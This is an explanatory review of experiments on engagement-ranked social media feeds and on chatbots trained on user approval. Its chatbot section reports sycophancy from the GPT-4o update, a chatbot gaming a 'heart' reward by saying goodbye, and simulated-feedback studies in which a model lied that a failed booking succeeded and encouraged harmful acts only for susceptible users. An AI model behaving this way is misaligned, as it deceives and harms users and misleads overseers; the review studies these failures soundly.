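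Random assignment makes it much more likely that the feed itself caused these differences. But Bluesky users lean left, and researchers built the engagement-ranked feed to imitate commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to X or Facebook.

### Hiding toxic posts

A ranked feed has a reason to select hostile posts only if hostility raises engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether it does. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For six weeks it hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, without telling them when the hiding began. A classifier identified text that at least three in ten people would probably call toxic. (A co-author's article in ProMarket gives the threshold as two in ten.)

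The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. Their engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations on an index that included time spent, reactions and advertisements seen. The largest effects were on Facebook, where time spent fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and advertisements seen fell by 27%. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

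The experiment measured the effect of removing toxic posts while the platforms' algorithms continued to choose the rest of the feed. The algorithms did not adapt by sending fewer toxic posts to the users for whom these were hidden. One objection is that any interference with a feed tuned for engagement might reduce engagement. In response, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which reducing politically like-minded content on Facebook had no effect on time spent. They also found that hiding toxic text barely changed the mix of topics.

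A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people helps answer the objection, because it did not involve anyone's usual feed. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click to view the comments, a relative increase of 18%. Clicking took their own time and earned them nothing extra.

To estimate whether the posts made people better or worse off, the researchers asked how much money participants would want for a future task that involved reading similar posts. They found some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one. The amount for a post with swearing but no hatred did not differ significantly from the amount for a neutral post. Participants also found the hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless one, but the post with swearing more entertaining. A feed trained on clicks through to the comments could promote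 both kinds, although people seem to mind only the hateful one.

The evidence on welfare is weaker than the evidence on engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues stated in their 2025 abstract that engagement and welfare are "not necessarily aligned". By May 2026 they had revised the abstract to report only that toxic content triggers curiosity and raises engagement.

### How far to trust what people say

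Surveys are also proxies for what users want. Someone who enjoys political fights may say no to an angry tweet because that seems more respectable. If that were the main reason for Milli and colleagues' results, people should also have rejected attacks on their opponents. But selecting tweets by their answers left such attacks about as common as in the ranked feed, so participants do not seem to have given only respectable answers. Tiredness is harder to rule out because the survey took about half an hour, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

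What users say they want also depends on whether the question makes them think of their actual or their ideal preferences. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on each. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But they felt that those based on ideal preferences made better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for the service that provided them and to use it again. Milli and colleagues asked only whether people wanted to see such tweets, so some may have answered with enjoyment in mind and others with their ideals. Brady and colleagues asked about enjoyment, which could favour a tempting feed, but people still preferred the less toxic feed to the engagement-ranked one.

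Evidence from inside the industry gives less support to the surveys. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that users often prefer "sensitive" content, a category that includes nudity, abuse and extremely partisan politics. When platforms show less of it, they tend to retain fewer users. Low-quality content attracts clicks but usually drives people away, so platforms already have a reason to demote it. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, the researcher Jonathan Stray likewise said that engagement ranking helps platforms keep users and is not universally bad for those users.

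Long-term use is better evidence of what people want than a click, but as the previous section explained, people may keep returning to a feed that has become much less worthwhile. Sensitive content is also a broad category, so a fall in return visits after a platform removes nudity and swearing does not show that people want hostile political posts. The small overall gain in Milli and colleagues' survey supports Stray's point that engagement ranking can sometimes serve users, but in the same survey it served them badly on political tweets.

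### What a chronological feed favours

A chronological feed is a ranking too, and it favours people who post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models an account's visibility in such a feed as proportional to how much it posts. If a user follows 100 accounts, and one posts 50 times a day while the others post once each, the busy account supplies 50 of the 149 daily posts, or about a third of the feed. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) points out that newer posts also push out older ones regardless of quality.

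A chronological feed is a low standard for usefulness because it isn't designed to pick the best posts, so a ranked feed ought to beat it easily. Twitter's ranked feed improved users' ratings only slightly, and for political tweets it did worse than the chronological feed.

Comparing the ranked and chronological feeds at one moment is more likely to underestimate than overestimate how much hostility ranking has added over several years. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and that people who post may learn to write what it promotes. Both processes could make posts in the chronological feed angrier over time and shrink the difference between the two feeds.

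Mastodon is a social network with mainly chronological feeds, and most of the users interviewed for *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) preferred that order. They liked seeing what they had missed, and felt powerless against the algorithms of large platforms. But one participant missed having posts ranked by relevance. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group convened at Georgetown University, calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false one.

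### Who took part

Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. About 77% leaned left, and 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in the national survey. The main political results also held among right-leaning participants analysed separately, so the skew is unlikely to have created these effects, though it could have changed their average size.

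Epstein and colleagues matched their participants to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, but people willing to install an extension that records their feed may differ from other users in ways that quotas do not correct. Participants in the toxic-content experiment reported spending more than half of their Facebook and Twitter time on a computer, and people who mainly use phones may respond differently.

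None of these studies compared feeds on TikTok or Instagram, where photos and videos matter more than written arguments. The two studies of X examined feeds from February 2023 and autumn 2024, before X replaced much of its ranking code and changed how heavily it weighted replies. Repeating these two studies would show whether Bier's boost for friends' posts reduced the anger in people's feeds, and whether people now want the political posts that X selects.

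## What ranked feeds do to attitudes and to what gets posted

Ranked feeds tend to select angrier political posts than chronological feeds do. The largest experiments on how this affects users, run on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, did not find that ranked feeds made people more hostile to the other party. Later experiments on X did shift political attitudes, but they changed the feed in different ways and shifted different attitudes.

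### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns both platforms, ran the experiments with outside academics. In August 2020 it placed invitations at the top of American adults' feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group of those who accepted saw a chronological feed, while the rest kept the ranked one. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises them.

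People with the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms, liked and commented less, and moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of what people saw, down from 53.7%, and sources on the other political side supplied 18.7%, down from 20.7%. More posts came from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023).

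Even so, the two groups did not differ detectably in their hostility to the other party, their views on issues, their knowledge of the news or their turnout. Two related experiments also found no effect on polarisation. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, involved 23,377 users and cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

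These null results do not rule out small effects. The experiments measured affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one, and could detect an average change of about 0.03 SD. In the United States, affective polarisation has grown by roughly 1.1 SD in four decades, or just under 0.03 SD a year, so the experiments could have missed an effect equal to a year of that growth.

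### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The ranked feed in the comparison was also unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

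Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes reduced such content by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained only about 22% less than the chronological feed (0.591/0.76 ≈ 0.78). The true correction is uncertain because the changes were in place for only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

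The criticism bears less directly on the polarisation result. The emergency changes may have made the ranked feed milder than usual, which could have hidden a benefit of the chronological feed, but nobody has shown this. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Science* concluded that the paper needed no correction, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions and had no control over the paper's conclusions. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought Meta had influenced the research agenda too much but called the studies rigorous.

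### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments took the ranked feed away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the opposite change. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers, who worked independently of X, paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. Because feeds were assigned at random, half of each group had to switch.

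The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column are.

| Outcome | Chronological to ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
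| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Index of all views on policy and current news (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |

A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their hostility to the other party. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly moved among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

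Switching off the ranked feed had an estimated effect on opinions close to zero. If the feed's influence ended when people stopped using it, opinions should have become about 0.12 SD more liberal, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out even half that shift. Gauthier and colleagues argue that people discover accounts through the ranked feed and choose to follow them. Those accounts' posts keep appearing after a user returns to the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off does not undo its influence. This could also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no change in attitudes.

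Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The researchers also recorded what each person's chronological feed contained at the end, whichever feed that person had been using. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched than for those who had stayed. But only 599 people provided this recording. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, the comparison includes only about 150 people.

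After seven weeks, 25.2% of people new to the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, close to the 23.4% among people who had been on it all along. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, the figure was 19.6%. These results also fit the explanation that the feed shifts opinions early and the shift then persists.

However, people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who choose a chronological feed may still react differently to a ranked one. The experiment did not switch the same people to the ranked feed for several weeks and then back, which would be the most direct test.

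### Where the political tilt came from

X's ranking raised the share of conservative posts in people's feeds from 14.6% to 17.1%, and of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The share of posts from news organisations changed much more, falling from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Some of the shift in opinion may therefore come from seeing fewer news reports as well as more conservative commentary.

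Optimising for engagement could produce such a tilt without anyone intending it, if conservative posts attracted more replies and likes. The ranked feed did favour popular posts, which averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. But a company can also favour one side through the weights and filters it chooses or the way it treats particular accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the results depend on the owner's preferences. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences are unlikely to explain the whole tilt. Comparing the two feeds shows that X's ranking changed opinions, but not how much of the change came from optimising for engagement.

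### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. They changed only the hostile political posts in a feed. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

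A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight themes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these themes counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the average feed.

After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. For one group, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced the number people saw by 91%. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. For another group, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

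Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. By the paper's estimate, each shift equals about three years of the national trend. The effects were similar for both parties, but their size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming. Oddly, adding about 11 posts a day had as large an effect as moving 85 down the feed. The inserted posts may have been unusually prominent, or the similar sizes may be a coincidence.

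In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts reported less anger, by 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by nearly 4. Surveys after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these effects were probably brief.

The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent on X, but accounts of the published version describe a small drop in use. People shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog reports that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

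This experiment shows that hostile posts can change feelings between parties, while Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not change them. Both can be true, because the switch probably changes the number of hostile posts by much less than 91%.

A longer experiment found a similarly small effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, such as a feed that promoted constructive posts or one that added reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Participants became warmer towards the other party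 and cooler towards their own.

An effect of 0.027 SD is just below what the 2020 experiments could detect, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. An effect this small could also be due to chance, since Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, but all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, which makes chance less likely. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less polarising feed need not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

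### How ranking changes what people post

All these experiments changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's the same. But politicians, publishers and ordinary users may learn to write what ranking promotes, which would change chronological feeds too.

Suppose that 10% of political posts are hostile before a platform introduces ranking. The ranked feed favours these posts, users notice and write more of them, and two years later 20% of political posts are hostile. A chronological feed now shows 20% hostile posts, and the ranked feed shows 25%. Researchers who switch a few thousand users to the chronological feed will measure a difference of 5 percentage points. The full effect of ranking is 15 points, but the comparison misses 10 of them because they are present in both feeds.

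Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 experiments. Participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and shared.

In a 2021 study of 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, William Brady and colleagues found that people whose outraged tweets drew more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage afterwards. Two smaller experiments, in which the researchers controlled the feedback, had similar results. Ranking can strengthen this learning by showing outraged posts to more people, which can bring those posts more likes and shares.

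Political parties also reported adapting to Facebook's 2018 change, which gave more weight to comments and reactions. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal described internal Facebook research in which one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. The team's account is unusually direct evidence about motives, but the figures are one team's estimate, and a party has reason to blame Facebook for its own negative campaigning.

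People may also copy the tone of what they read. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from users, those users' own posts became less toxic. In the Bluesky experiment, however, eight weeks with an engagement-ranked feed did not significantly change what people posted, which is evidence against rapid imitation by ordinary users. It is weaker evidence about professional authors, because the experiment changed what participants saw but not how many people saw their posts.

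In a 2026 commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, David Clementson describes ranking as a selection environment in which the kinds of message that spread become more common. Ranking could therefore seriously damage the supply of information even if its effects on individual readers are weak or mixed.

The argument is plausible, but null results from experiments on individual users are not evidence against it, so it needs separate tests. A platform could introduce a new formula in some countries before others and compare what authors in each country post. Stray and colleagues think that authors' incentives may matter more than the effects they measured, and expect these incentives to strengthen the benefits of a better feed. Their experiment could not test this because authors had no reason to change their posts for a few thousand people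 with a browser extension.

### Well-being

The best evidence that social media lowers well-being comes from experiments that ask people to leave it altogether. For the 2020 election project, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and had a random subset deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. In a 2025 paper, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD for Facebook users and 0.04 SD for Instagram users, compared with people who left for only a week.

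Changing the ranking has not produced a similar gain. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being from switching X's algorithm on or off, and Stray and colleagues found none from their alternative feeds. Participants reported slightly worse experiences with the alternatives, mainly with the two that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. These results are compatible with the deactivation study, because leaving a platform frees up time and removes everything on it, whereas a new ranking changes only which posts people see. All the participants were adults, so the experiments provide little evidence about teenagers, who are at the centre of many lawsuits over harm from social media.

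## Chatbots trained on user approval

A chatbot writes its own replies, unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts that people have already written. Training a chatbot to win approval can therefore change the content of its advice as well as the order in which people see things.

Chatbots run on language models, which first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train the models on examples of good answers, and after that on ratings of answers.

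### From ratings to a reward model

Paid annotators usually compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Users more often give a single reaction, such as a thumbs-up. People cannot rate every answer that the chatbot writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. When the ratings are comparisons, the reward model gives each answer a score r and predicts that

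P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one annotators will choose. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. If annotators choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, training the reward model moves A's score to about 0.4 above B's. The chatbot then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. The score is a proxy for the answer's worth to the person who asked.

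Suppose a user has clearly decided to put their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks for an opinion. The better answer warns them, but 60% of raters prefer one that encourages them. At first the chatbot encourages such users 20% of the time. In one common training method, the chatbot writes four answers, a reward model trained on the raters' preferences scores them, and the chatbot learns from the one with the highest score. The probability that at least one of the four is encouraging is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and the reward model will score that one above any warning. If the chatbot learns to copy the winning answers, it will encourage 59% of such users after one round and 97% after two. It will then hardly ever give a warning, even though 40% of raters preferred one. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

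Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. Researchers had found it in language models by 2022. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), there was some evidence that training on human ratings contributed to sycophancy, but it was unclear how much of it was already present in the text the models had learned from.

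### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

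OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

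OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account three days later said the update had added a reward signal based on these ratings, though OpenAI may have used them in other ways before. The company did not publish the new signal's weight or compare the update with a version trained without it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy the signal caused.

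Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. A/B tests were poorly suited to catching sycophancy because they record thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to please people would score well on all three.

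Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to base training more on users' long-term satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up but harder to measure.

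### What happened when Meta trained a chatbot to win hearts

Meta ran a more controlled test of training on user reactions and published the numbers. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict which replies would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

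| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, so they are a proxy too. Even so, the two proxies diverged as the weight on hearts rose. The 28% rise in hearts amounts to only about 28 more per 100,000 replies.

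Training for hearts mainly made the chatbot more cheerful. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing requests.

People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to end conversations, an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

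Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users, and hearts rose when Han and colleagues trained on it. But hearts were a weak measure of whether an answer was useful, and predicting them more accurately would not have changed that. Han and colleagues considered the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance.

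### Learning which users to mislead

A chatbot's responses can also depend on information about the person rating them. Williams and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The simulations covered four situations: therapy-like conversations, booking a trip, deciding whether to do something risky, and discussing politics.

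The model was almost entirely harmless at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In the booking scenario, the tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy scenario, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted encouragement.

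Real users would not all reward such answers, so the researchers divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. One group was easily influenced and rated harmful encouragement highly, while the other preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

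A more flexible model could have helped the small group when the problem was skewed training data, but here the flexibility causes the harm. The model can earn higher ratings from the 2% of users who are susceptible without losing any from the other 98%, so training rewards it for treating even a tiny group differently. Average scores reveal little of this harm. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, any difference disappeared.

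Two remedies worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data was more effective, but in the booking scenario the assistant stopped lying and began to discourage people from travelling in subtler ways, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

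Nobody has established that a deployed chatbot learned to do this from real users. The simulated ratings were designed to be exploitable, and the descriptions gave the model unusually clear clues about each person's character. The result did hold when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, and chatbots that remember earlier conversations could collect similar clues.

### How sycophantic current models are

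Measurements depend heavily on what researchers count as sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models from the period of GPT-4o endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, human replies endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. (The paper's text gives this as "48% higher", but its chart plots differences from the human rate.) The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

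These percentages count only replies that explicitly took a side. For the median model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice, so most replies neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The Reddit result is harder to dismiss because it compares the models' replies with a clear human verdict, though forum members can be wrong.

More recent models are still sycophantic by a different measure. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models 60 opening messages in which a user described a decision and mentioned which way they were leaning. The models included GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and others behind leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. Neither this measure nor ratings of flattery and agreement have shown a significant trend since 2024.

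Companies report progress on their own tests. In 2025 OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy with GPT-5. In June 2026 Anthropic said that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. These claims can be true even if average sycophancy across the industry has not changed. A model could also become much less likely to endorse a false belief but still list more arguments for a user's plan than against it.

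In contrast, a third source, Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that sycophancy has grown worse. It describes Stanford researchers who tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, but that sycophancy was one of three that had worsened. The sources may disagree because they rely on different tests or models. Together, the three kinds of evidence give little support to the idea that sycophancy has gone away, and they do not settle whether it is falling.

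### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and half to a non-sycophantic version. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic version left people about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people read a single reply to an imagined conflict, and the effects were larger. Making the reply less warm or telling readers that a person had written it did not significantly change these effects.

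Sycophantic replies made people less willing to apologise, but people trusted those replies more and were more willing to use the chatbot again. They also rated the replies 9% higher in both experiments in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). A developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would be rewarding the sycophantic replies.

Conlon and Schwardmann found a more reassuring result for a wider range of decisions. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

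In the ordinary chatbot's replies, 62% of the arguments supported the person's leaning. The gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 SD smaller than among people who decided alone, where it was about 1.03 SD. Of 249 surveyed experts, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen, as would be expected if people took the arguments at face value. Even one-sided advice contained some facts and counterarguments, and people seem to have allowed for the slant. When the share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, the gap was no longer significantly smaller than without a chatbot.

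The two studies differ less than their headlines suggest. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with none. In both studies, more sycophancy left people closer to their original positions. A franker chatbot might therefore have narrowed the gap further in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, and a sycophantic one might still be better than no advice in some personal conflicts. One reason to doubt the second possibility is that a person describing a quarrel usually gives only one side, and the chatbot has no other source of facts.

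The studies also differ on what users like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Perhaps people prefer some validation to blunt disagreement but do not want more than current models already provide. If so, training on approval would eventually stop increasing sycophancy. OpenAI's experience is a reason not to rely on this limit. Users who tried its April 2025 update liked it, although they may have liked its other changes.

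### Whether companies tune chatbots for time spent

A company that sells advertising in its chatbot earns more when people use the chatbot more, and a company that makes a companion app depends on people coming back. Both therefore have an incentive to train for engagement, but the incentive is not evidence that they do.

Meta tested a training signal with user retention in mind. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. They also named continued conversation and next-day return as possible training signals, and proposed exploring retention in future work. But the chatbot was trained to earn hearts rather than to maximise time spent, and it closed conversations early, which is the opposite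 of what a company maximising time spent would want.

Usage can influence a chatbot even if it is never a reward in training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure patterns of use, so a version that people use more has an advantage when the company decides what to release, as with social media feeds.

OpenAI has since adopted rules that work against maximising use. In October 2025 it introduced a test for replies that foster unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. For teenagers, the company also trains it to avoid romantic role-play, and ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult cases involving emotional reliance among under-18s.

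Such tests check individual replies, so a chatbot could pass them while its developer favoured versions that people use for longer. To find out whether a company tunes its chatbot to increase the time people spend on it, outsiders would need to know its reward signals, their weights and the metrics it uses to decide A/B tests. Companion products may also face a conflict between warmth and accuracy. A *Nature* paper of April 2026, listed in the references of *Pander Score* (2026), reports in its title that training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

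## Changing what feeds optimise

A company can make a feed less dependent on engagement by adding other terms to its formula. Brown reproduces a simplified example:

value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

The first four terms predict what the user will do, and the last three estimate what kind of post it is. With these weights, a headline that makes the user five percentage points more likely to share a post adds 0.5 to the post's value. If it also makes a classifier five points more confident that the post is clickbait, the gain disappears. The extra terms can also come from surveys, approval across political divides, or users' own settings.

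### Predicting survey answers

Platforms can survey some users about individual posts and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, found that five of the seven were using such surveys by early 2024.

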